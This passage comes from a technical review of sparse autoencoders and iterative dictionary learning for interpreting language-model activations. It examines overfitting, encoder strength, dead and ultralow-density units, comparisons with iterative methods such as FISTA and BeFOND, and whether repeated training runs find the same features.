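with n = 512 and atoms of unit length. Unlike the Conjecture team, Bricken and colleagues didn't weaken the penalty for larger dictionaries. Otherwise, the penalty is the same guard against overfitting that sparse coding uses, so it can't explain why an SAE would overfit less.

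The shared encoder in an SAE probably limits noise fitting. Sparse coding fits each activation separately, so the code can adapt to any quirk in it, whereas in an SAE a quirk can affect the code only through weighted sums that also have to work for billions of other activations. Some noise fitting is still possible because training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to reduce the remaining error. With 4,096 atoms, the encoder matrix W also adds about 2.1 million numbers to fit, as many as the dictionary has.

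Many autoencoders have tied weights, meaning that W is the transpose of D. Bricken and colleagues trained W and D separately. In the example of atoms A and B with inner product 0.6, tied weights give a reading of 0.6 for B when the activation equals A. A separate encoder can detect B with the direction (B − 0.6A)/0.64, which has inner product 0 with A and 1 with B, so the false reading disappears. However, this direction has length 1.25, so it amplifies random noise by a quarter.

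They saw something similar in their trained SAEs. Three atoms responded to kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The atoms pointed in similar directions, but their encoder directions were further apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated part of the work in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with the paper. In his SAE, the median cosine similarity between an atom and its encoder direction was only 0.5.

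Separate weights make the encoder stronger. Bricken and colleagues wanted this extra capacity and described the encoder as a linear approximation to multi-step sparse coding. Wanting a stronger encoder is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method's weakness is an advantage, and the paper doesn't explain how much strength would be too much.

The SAE subtracts the offset b before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the atoms don't have to represent the typical activation. The offset starts at the geometric median of the data. It doesn't specifically address overfitting. On toy problems, the "bounce" at the true dictionary size disappeared without the offset.

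### Dead units

Some hidden units of an SAE stop responding during training, which wastes atoms. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, Bricken and colleagues looked for units that had been silent for the previous 12,500 steps. They then restarted each dead unit as follows:

1. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations.
2. Draw one of these activations, with a probability proportional to its squared loss.
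3. Scale this activation to unit length and use it as the unit's new atom.
4. Point the unit's encoder weights in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length for live units, and set its threshold to zero.
5. Clear the records that the optimiser, Adam, keeps for these weights.

Restarting atoms helped the SAE find more interpretable features and reduced the total loss, but it doesn't itself protect against overfitting. Each new atom starts as a copy of a single activation that the SAE reconstructs badly, which may just be an oddity. The protection comes from further training on new data, which lasts at least 900,000 steps after the last restart and can move the atom towards something more general.

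A unit that represents a very rare feature may also be restarted and lose its atom. The 12,500 steps cover about 102 million activations. If the feature occurs at random on one token in 100 million, its unit has about a one in three chance of never activating in that time. At one in 10 million, the risk is negligible.

Bricken and colleagues found that dead units were more common when the data was redundant, for example when they repeated activations or took too many tokens from one text. Other causes included high learning rates and small batches. In his thesis chapter on noisy training, Bricken suggests that Adam gradually kills rarely active units because it keeps updating them from an outdated average of past gradients. If the same thing happens in SAEs, units for rare features would be the most likely to die.

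### Eight billion activations

The data probably did more to prevent sample overfitting than anything in the architecture. Bricken and colleagues ran the language model on 40 million stretches of text and sampled 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion activations. They shuffled these and trained on about 8.2 billion of them, in a million steps with batches of 8,192. They used no activation twice, which they considered important.

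The training loss was therefore already close to a held-out loss, as in Ghosh and colleagues' later runs. The dictionary of 4,096 atoms had 2 million activations per atom and the largest, with 131,072 atoms, had 62,500, while the Conjecture team's largest dictionary had fewer than 150. With the same settings as before and the encoder included, Vainsencher and colleagues' worst-case bound limits the gap between training and held-out error to about 0.06 for 4,096 atoms and 0.35 for 131,072, on a scale where an all-zero code has an error of 1. The true gap is probably much smaller, although the bound assumes independent activations.

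So much data mainly helps with rare features. The table shows how often a feature would be active in three sets of training activations. For Cunningham and colleagues, who published their SAE paper a few weeks before Anthropic's, it uses the upper end of the range they give.

| Frequency of the feature | Conjecture (15 million) | Cunningham and colleagues (50 million) | Bricken and colleagues (8.2 billion) |
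|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 819,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 15 | 50 | 8,190 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 | 5 | 819 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.015 | 0.05 | 8 |

A feature that is active on one token in 10 million would occur about 800 times in Anthropic's data, which may be enough to learn its direction. In 50 million activations, it would occur about five times, and an atom could easily fit the peculiarities of those five tokens. However, the 800 occurrences are not all independent examples, because several can come from the same text. If the feature were active on 20 sampled tokens in each text containing it, the 800 occurrences would come from only about 40 texts.

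Bricken and colleagues report that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, as one would expect if too little data causes sample overfitting. But they didn't repeat activations, so more data also meant longer training, and some of the improvement may have come from fixing undertraining.

### What the atoms represented

Bricken and colleagues' best-documented atom responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the atom is active. That share rises to 98% when the atom is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages. When they removed the atom's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they fixed its coefficient at a high value, the model produced Arabic script.

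To judge typical atoms, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 groups of examples from 162 atoms and neurons without knowing which was which. The groups covered the whole range of activity, whereas Yun and colleagues checked only the strongest examples. On a scale up to 14, the median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. In another test, Anthropic's language model Claude read a description of an atom or neuron and judged which tokens that atom or neuron should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

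When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, the dictionary of 4,096 atoms preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 atoms preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues think these figures overstate the reconstruction's quality, because the baseline is a model with its MLP layer switched off. They found that training a new model with a small MLP could produce similarly high percentages.

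The tests of an atom's effect on the output are the most relevant to whether a method finds features the model itself doesn't use. An SAE learns only from activations, so if one of its atoms also has a sensible effect on the output, the model probably uses that direction. Bricken and colleagues published no such tests for atoms from an iterative method. If those atoms had also passed, there would be little reason to call the method too strong.

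Larger dictionaries divided features into narrower ones, which the paper calls feature splitting. The 512-atom dictionary had one atom for base64 text, and the 4,096-atom dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the team noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. An atom that looks like an artefact may therefore represent a real distinction nobody has noticed yet.

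Other splits are harder to judge. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred atoms for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues considered the possibility that the model represents "the" and the subject matter separately, and that the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to merge them. For example, if two perpendicular directions are both active at strength 1, representing them with separate atoms incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single atom along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a coefficient of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

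Neither more data nor a weaker encoder would remove this incentive. Still, Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably uses some of these combinations. A single direction for "the" in physics text can make exactly the nouns that follow "the" there more likely, while separate directions for "the" and for physics could only add their predictions together.

### Units that are almost never active

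Not all of the SAE's 4,096 atoms were interpretable. The dictionary had 168 dead atoms and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their analysis.

In many of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, the atoms' firing frequencies formed two clusters, with peaks in one example at about one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all atoms in the more frequent cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the "ultralow density" cluster were. The team thought the rare atoms were probably an artefact of training the SAE, but couldn't explain them. With longer training, more of these atoms stopped firing entirely.

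A unit active on one token in 10 million would have been active about 800 times during training, the same as the rare feature in the table. Frequency alone therefore can't distinguish a real but rare feature from an artefact. The team could often separate the clusters by also using each unit's threshold and the inner product of its atom and encoder direction. In large dictionaries with a strong penalty, the frequencies of the two clusters overlapped.

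Nanda found no dead units, but more than half of his units were in an ultralow cluster, which he defined as active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all the units in this cluster had the same encoder direction but different atoms, and on one input 95% of them were active together. The same direction appeared when he retrained from other random starting points, so he suspected it reflected something real in the model, but he couldn't interpret it. When he forced an SAE to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

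Both explanations could be partly right, because a real but unusual direction in the activations could attract hundreds of units that don't represent separate features. Either way, these units are unlikely to result from overfitting to the sample, given the amount of fresh data. An SAE can evidently produce many atoms that match no recognisable feature, which is the kind of failure Henighan and Olah had hoped it would avoid.

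### No reliable measure of success

The total-information measure from May 2023 had identified the right dictionary size on synthetic data, but on the language model it generally didn't track how interpretable the atoms seemed or how sparse the codes were. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active atoms per token had lower total information than sparser ones with larger errors.

How Anthropic estimated information may be part of the reason. The May version sorted coefficients into 100 bins, so a coefficient below about 1% of the largest one could share a bin with zero. A code could then have hundreds of small non-zero coefficients and still take few bits to write down. The synthetic data had a fixed number of active features and wouldn't have exposed this weakness. Another possibility is that the activations have no single correct dictionary to find.

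Bricken and colleagues relied instead on unit frequencies, reconstruction error, toy models with known answers and inspecting atoms by hand. Only the toy models could show directly that a dictionary had found false features, so they are a likely source of the judgement that standard methods overfit. But toy models and small MNIST networks are much simpler than a language model, and a method that fails on a small sample from one of them might work on billions of real activations.

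### The parallel work by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues built directly on the Conjecture report. They recommended SAEs because the method scales, needs only unlabelled activations and takes far less computation than training the language model. A typical run took less than an hour on one graphics card. They did not cite overfitting by other methods as a reason.

They mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Their SAE used tied weights, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it. It had no decoder offset, and they did not restart dead units. Tied weights worked well on the residual stream, but many units died on MLP activations, where separate weights kept more of them active.

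GPT-4 described each atom from five passages in which the atom was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activity on ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random. The atom's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied a great deal; the first five atoms of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

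The comparison covered 150 directions from each of several methods, including individual dimensions, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions whose activity is as far as possible from a bell curve. The SAE scored clearly higher than the other methods in early layers of Pythia-70M, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and barely higher than the others in the last layer. It still led when the test used only random passages, although all scores fell.

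None of these baselines is an iterative sparse coding method such as K-SVD, and standard principal and independent component analysis can't find more directions than there are dimensions. The comparison therefore doesn't test Anthropic's claim. It doesn't show a benefit from overcompleteness either, because dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored similarly, although the larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately.

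Sample overfitting was a greater risk for Cunningham and colleagues than for Anthropic. They used 5 to 50 million activations, usually for one to three passes, but trained the dictionaries in the main comparison for ten. With 1,024 atoms, even the smallest dataset had about 5,000 different activations per atom, so sample overfitting probably didn't affect common features.

Their reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the reconstructions replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens. Like Anthropic, they also looked for a sign of a single correct dictionary and didn't find one. As they varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a best setting. They took this as some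 evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model used the atoms. In sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They replaced some of the coefficients with those from a sentence containing another name and measured how much the prediction changed. They needed to change fewer SAE atoms than principal components for the same effect. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity helped isolate directions the model uses.

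### How far overfitting explains the choice

Working around overfitting was at most part of Anthropic's reason for choosing SAEs, and it is not among the reasons Cunningham and colleagues gave. Nor was it why image researchers developed one-pass encoders or why the Conjecture team chose the SAE. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them alongside other approaches. Trenton Bricken was the first at Anthropic to implement SAEs, and he argued for their use.

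Overfitting may help explain why Anthropic gave up the alternatives. Anthropic's stated worry about strong methods was a real motive, and probably comes closest to explaining the half-sentence in the introduction. But scale would have been reason enough to choose the SAE even if MOD and K-SVD had worked perfectly on small problems. Neither team published a comparison between an SAE and an iterative method on the same language model activations.

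## Tests of stronger encoders, 2024–2026

If iterative inference caused the overfitting that Anthropic reported, bringing it back should make the features worse. Since 2024, several groups have put stronger encoders on SAEs or learned whole dictionaries with iterative methods. Most of them wanted to recover what a one-pass encoder loses, not to test for overfitting, but their results are still relevant to that question.

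### Shrinkage

An SAE loses some accuracy to its L1 penalty, whatever its encoder. Suppose it has one atom, λ is 1, and an activation lies along the atom at strength 2. Training then favours the coefficient x that minimises

(x − 2)² + |x|.

For positive x, the derivative is 2(x − 2) + 1, which is zero at x = 1.5. The correct value, 2, has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 2. A coefficient of 1.5 has an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 1.5, for a lower total of 1.75. The penalty reduces every coefficient above 0.5 by 0.5, so a coefficient of 10 shrinks by 5% and a coefficient of 1 shrinks by half.

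Iterative methods with an L1 penalty also shrink coefficients, so a fair comparison of encoders has to distinguish better choices of atoms from better estimates of their coefficients.

Newer SAE designs address shrinkage while still encoding in a single pass. Gated SAEs compute whether an atom is active separately from how strongly it is active, and penalise only the first computation. JumpReLU SAEs give each atom a threshold, pass readings above it through unchanged, and penalise the number of active atoms instead of the sum of their coefficients. TopK SAEs return to Makhzani and Frey's method of keeping only the k largest readings, and need no L1 penalty.

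None of these designs fully restores explaining away. For example, when atoms A and B again have an inner product of 0.6 and the activation equals A, the encoder may score A at 1 and B at 0.6. A TopK SAE with k = 2 then keeps both unless a third atom scores higher than B.

### A search in place of the encoder

The simplest experiment keeps a trained SAE's dictionary and replaces only its encoder. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes one such experiment, called inference-time optimisation, which replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit. This search algorithm is a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that updates the coefficients with a gradient step after selecting each dictionary element, instead of refitting them exactly.

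A search like this could beat the encoder merely by undoing shrinkage. According to one of the researchers, the team tested for this with two controls. In one, the SAE's encoder chose the atoms and an optimiser set their coefficients. In the other, a learned scaling factor corrected the encoder's coefficients. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it probably also chose better atoms.

This is little evidence about overfitting, because a search that fits each activation separately should fit it better whether or not the extra precision means anything. The dictionary also came from an ordinary SAE, whereas Anthropic's complaint was about standard dictionary learning as a whole. The team published the work among short notes that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper".

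### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the best sparse code and the one a trained encoder produces. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a one-layer encoder is not expressive enough, even when a search could recover every code.

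They suppose that an activation of n dimensions holds m features, with m greater than n, and that any two features can occur together. When feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, its unit must read 1. The other units may read zero or less before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the readings before the ReLU add up, so unit 1 reads 1 plus whatever feature 2 contributes. The correct reading is still 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero.

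The same holds for every pair, so a table of each unit's reading for each feature must have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank m. But the readings are computed from activations with n dimensions, so the rank can't exceed n. Since m is larger than n, no such encoder exists.

The theorem is about producing an exact code for every permitted combination and gives no estimate of how large the errors are. It is therefore compatible with Rangamani and colleagues' proof that a ReLU layer close to the true dictionary will probably activate the right atoms. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for noisy data. If an atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the atom is present. This limit applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders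 but not to TopK, where each unit's output also depends on the other units.

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much the gap matters on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They compared an SAE, an SAE-like network with an extra encoder layer (an MLP encoder) and sparse coding. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's codes correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the other methods' did. Sparse coding and the MLP encoder found dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. Sparse coding needed about as many arithmetic operations as an MLP encoder with 256 hidden units.

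The training set had only 1,024 examples, or 64 per atom, which is close to what MNIST provides for a dictionary of 1,000 atoms. Sparse coding still learned a better dictionary than the SAE, so sample overfitting can't have been severe. The test couldn't detect noise fitting, because the data contained no noise.

### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each dictionary had 16,896 atoms for 768-dimensional activations. The activations came from 406 million tokens of web text, about 24,000 tokens per atom. The iterative method was a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), in which active atoms suppress similar ones. It ran for 100 steps per batch.

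They scored interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues had. GPT-4o described 500 atoms from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate the atoms. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active atoms per token | Dead atoms | Median interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
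| Extra layer (MLP) | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative (LCA) | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on error, sparsity and interpretability, the opposite of what one would expect if stronger encoders found less natural features. The LCA is harder to judge because it used about half as many atoms per token, so its higher error isn't surprising, and O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for this scale. Its features were about as interpretable as the SAE's, so these scores show no sign that iterative inference harmed interpretability.

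O'Neill and colleagues report a test statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the methods, but the Kruskal–Wallis statistic for 1,500 scores can't exceed 1,499, so the test or its description contains an error. High interpretability scores also may not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites experiments in which SAEs whose atoms had barely moved from random starting directions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

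O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the idea that only simple encoders give interpretable features. They also argue that Anthropic's restriction is too strict, because activations in a deep network come from many rounds of attention and MLP layers. That argument concerns how earlier layers computed the features, whereas the worry that an encoder can be too strong concerns which features later layers can use. The scores measured only whether a description predicts a feature's activity, and a feature can be easy to describe but have no effect on the output.

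### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

Inference-time optimisation adds a search after the dictionary has been trained. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead built a search, matching pursuit, into the SAE, so that the dictionary is trained to work with it. Their MP-SAE runs the search for a fixed number of steps, and training adjusts the atoms by passing gradients back through every step.

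The design is meant for hierarchical features, where a broad feature such as "animal" occurs with a narrower one such as "dog". The search can account for the broad feature and then look for the narrow one in what remains. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly argues that one-pass encoders struggle to extract concepts whose directions overlap strongly.

MP-SAE is weaker than orthogonal matching pursuit because it never revises a coefficient. Suppose an activation is the sum of two unit-length atoms, A at strength 1 and B at strength 0.5, and the inner product of A and B is 0.6. The activation's inner product is 1.3 with A and 1.1 with B. MP-SAE picks A first and gives it a coefficient of 1.3, which includes part of B's contribution. B then gets only 1.1 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.32. Orthogonal matching pursuit would refit both coefficients and get the correct 1 and 0.5. Costa and colleagues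 found that the error remaining after each step was often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far, which suggests that trained dictionaries partly avoid this problem.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) criticise the method in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* for these inflated coefficients and for being unable to drop an atom it picked by mistake. They prefer FISTA, which adjusts all the coefficients together and can drop atoms later. With an L1 penalty, FISTA also converges to the best code, which a greedy search isn't guaranteed to find.

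### New combinations of familiar features

A trained encoder is fitted to the combinations of features in its training data, while a search starts from scratch on each activation. To test whether this difference matters, Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial activations and left some combinations out of the training data. One feature appeared only with features from one half of the set in training, and only with features from the other half in the test.

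One series of experiments used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with ten active at a time and no noise. On recovery of the codes, where 1 is perfect, classical dictionary learning with FISTA scored about 0.5 with 100 training examples and about 0.98 with 1,000. Sample overfitting would explain the low score with one example per atom, and ten per atom were enough to avoid it. The SAEs never scored above about 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

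The classical method also worked on the new combinations. A classifier trained on its codes to tell whether one feature was strongly active reached 88% accuracy on these combinations, compared with 68% for a classifier trained on the raw activations. Classifiers trained on the SAEs' codes scored below 68%.

However, the SAEs may have been badly tuned. Those with ReLU and JumpReLU activated about 90% of their atoms on each example, although only 10% of the features were present. Their training penalty was 1,000 times weaker than FISTA's, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues report a check that varied only FISTA's penalty. SAEs with a weak penalty also found the wrong atoms in Conjecture's tests.

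Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute poor recovery more to the dictionary than to the encoder. When they ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by SAEs, recovery stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for dictionaries that FISTA had helped to learn. The paper also describes these hybrids of FISTA and SAE dictionaries as consistently better than the SAEs, though a gap remained. If strong inference led to overfitted dictionaries, the SAE dictionaries should have been better than those learned with FISTA.

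The TopK SAE is an exception. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true directions. Its dictionary scored about 0.87, apparently with FISTA computing the codes, while the codes from the SAE's own encoder scored no more than 0.45. The encoder seems to have been this SAE's main problem.

All the methods failed on larger problems. With 10,000 features, classical dictionary learning scored only about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the SAE dictionaries "do not overfit or drift" but never converge. They base this on runs with 5,000 features, where similarity to the true directions stayed low throughout training. But the runs at both sizes had only 5,000 training examples, which is one per atom at 5,000 features and one for every two atoms at 10,000. A dictionary could fit so few examples closely without ever approaching the true directions, so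 low similarity doesn't rule out overfitting. The poor results at these sizes may be due more to a lack of data than to the methods.

They also compared the methods on language models, using eight text classification datasets. In Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, a classifier using classical codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% using a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% using raw activations. In Pythia-70M, with 2,048 atoms and only 50,000 training tokens, the scores were 92.4% for classical codes and 92.2% for both SAE codes and raw activations. Iterative dictionary learning therefore works on real activations without an obvious loss of quality. As in Coates and Ng's image experiments, though, a classifier that can combine thousands of atoms may do well even if few of them mean anything. No combinations were deliberately withheld, either, so this comparison doesn't test the advantage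 seen on artificial data.

### An iterative method tested by intervention

Vafaii, Olshausen and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and treats each atom as either present or absent. It starts with a guess at the probability that each atom is present, then updates these probabilities repeatedly. During these updates, atoms that explain part of the activation lower the probabilities of atoms that overlap them.

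BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. With plain gradient descent, the atom for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 moves on average 10,000 times less than an equally inaccurate atom for a feature that is always active. Many SAEs use the optimiser Adam, which can reduce this difference but doesn't remove it, according to Vafaii and colleagues' analysis. BeFOND rescales the updates to cancel the difference. This is exact only under idealised conditions, but on artificial data BeFOND recovered rare features better than the SAEs did. Removing the competition between atoms made recovery worse as the features overlapped more.

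For the language model test, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms on 2,304-dimensional activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. The table shows results for the largest dictionary size. Gemma Scope is a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. The mean-field method is also iterative and trains its dictionary with the standard Adam optimiser.

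| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one atom | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% | 0.827 |
| Mean-field | 50 million | 75.1% | 0.685 |
| Best SAE on the same data | 50 million | 77.4% | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 77.4% | 0.756 |

The accuracy column shows the average over 113 classification tasks, each using a single atom. This is a stricter test than classification from whole codes, because a classifier with one input can't combine meaningless atoms. The best SAE in that column has a different design from the best in the last column.

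At this size, BeFOND had only about 95 training tokens per atom, fewer than the Conjecture team's largest dictionary. With 16,384 atoms, it had about 3,000 per atom, yet its intervention score was lower, at 0.786. Severe sample overfitting should have made the larger dictionary score lower instead. But both tests select the most useful atoms for each task, so a larger dictionary offers more candidates, and any number of meaningless atoms could go unnoticed.

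The mean-field method scored below the best SAEs, so iterative inference alone is not enough to beat them. BeFOND differs from an SAE in its learning rule, its on-or-off atoms and its inference, and the main comparison on Gemma doesn't separate their effects on the gain. BeFOND also takes more computation per activation, which Vafaii and colleagues list as a limitation. David Klindt co-authored the BeFOND paper and those by O'Neill and by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, so the case for stronger inference still needs support from other groups.

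The RAVEL benchmark, which provides the intervention score, is the most relevant of these tests to Anthropic's "too strong" worry. A researcher changes selected atoms inside the model to alter one attribute, such as the country it associates with a city, and checks that other attributes, such as the city's language, stay the same. BeFOND scored 0.800 for changing the target attribute and 0.854 for preserving the others, compared with 0.719 and 0.776 for the best SAE trained on the same data. The model's output evidently depends on the directions BeFOND found for these attributes, so a strong method can find features that the model uses.

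The worry, however, is about additional features that the model doesn't use, and there may be room for many of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a layer with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring constant factors, recovering the code takes about 920 dimensions with a search and about 20,000 with a linear reading. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, so a search might recover features that no linear reading could. It is unknown whether the model's later layers can use those features.

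RAVEL doesn't measure how common such features are, because it tests only atoms selected for particular attributes. A direct test would take atoms that an iterative method finds but an SAE misses, change each by a comparable amount inside the model, and compare the effects on the output with those of changing the SAE's own atoms. The main results from O'Neill, Barin-Pacela, Vafaii and their colleagues don't include this comparison.

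## Whether repeated runs find the same features, 2024–2026

SAE training starts from random weights, generated from a seed that is unrelated to the language model. If a dictionary captures real structure in the activations, a second run with a different seed should therefore find the same atoms. This check doesn't require knowing the true features. When two runs disagree, the data did not determine some of their atoms, but runs that agree may still share the same mistakes because they minimise the same objective.

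### Identical data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

The atoms of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them between dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every atom in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30%.

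Most atoms had either a close match or a poor one, so the low share is not just a result of the choice of threshold. After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, making nine in total, an average of about 35% of the atoms in one run had no match in any of the other eight.

Sample overfitting probably doesn't explain why the runs found different features. The SAEs were trained on about 244,000 tokens per atom, and any chance patterns in the data were available to every run. Many unmatched atoms were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

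Agreement rose with longer training and fell when the SAE had more atoms or more active atoms per token. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

### Conflicting figures

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, both choices raised agreement.

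Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. When they matched atoms across runs of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms, the average cosine similarity was 0.80. This does not mean that 80% of the atoms matched. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

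Rare features were less consistent. Atoms active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Each of these atoms was active roughly 50 to 1,200 times over 500 million training tokens, so they may have varied because they had too little data. But there were only 127 of them, so they account for little of the overall disagreement.

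Low agreement between runs can also make SAEs seem worse at finding true features than they are. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data, SAEs with 160 atoms recovered 80 true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Each run had found nearly all the true features, but the surplus atoms differed between runs.

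Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. One likely reason is that many atoms in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were almost never active, which lowered those SAEs' average consistency.

### The same subspace with different atoms

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations but with different starting weights. For each atom in one run, they counted how many other runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the atoms were stable and about 10% were unstable.

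Removing unstable atoms hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Unstable atoms responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation more often than stable ones did. Each was active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, or 1.8 million times in a training run of a billion tokens, so most of them probably had enough examples to learn from.

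As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Undertraining or overfitting to the sample could explain the early fall but not the remaining 8%.

The unstable atoms differed from run to run but spanned nearly the same subspace. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an atom in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. As with the featureless plane in the first section, many sets of atoms could describe the points about equally well.

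The artificial data contained no noise, and the plane was real. The result still resembles noise fitting, because the atoms fill a region without matching its true directions and more data does not fix them. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable atoms in real models.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the atoms were stable across runs, although their automatically generated descriptions could still score well. The trained model's stable atoms are therefore unlikely to result from fitting noise alone, and repeating the run reveals a difference between the trained and random models that description scores can miss.

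### Making runs agree

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its atoms became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions slightly reduce reconstruction error. Other researchers have tied atoms to examples in the data, or trained several SAEs together with a penalty for differences between them.

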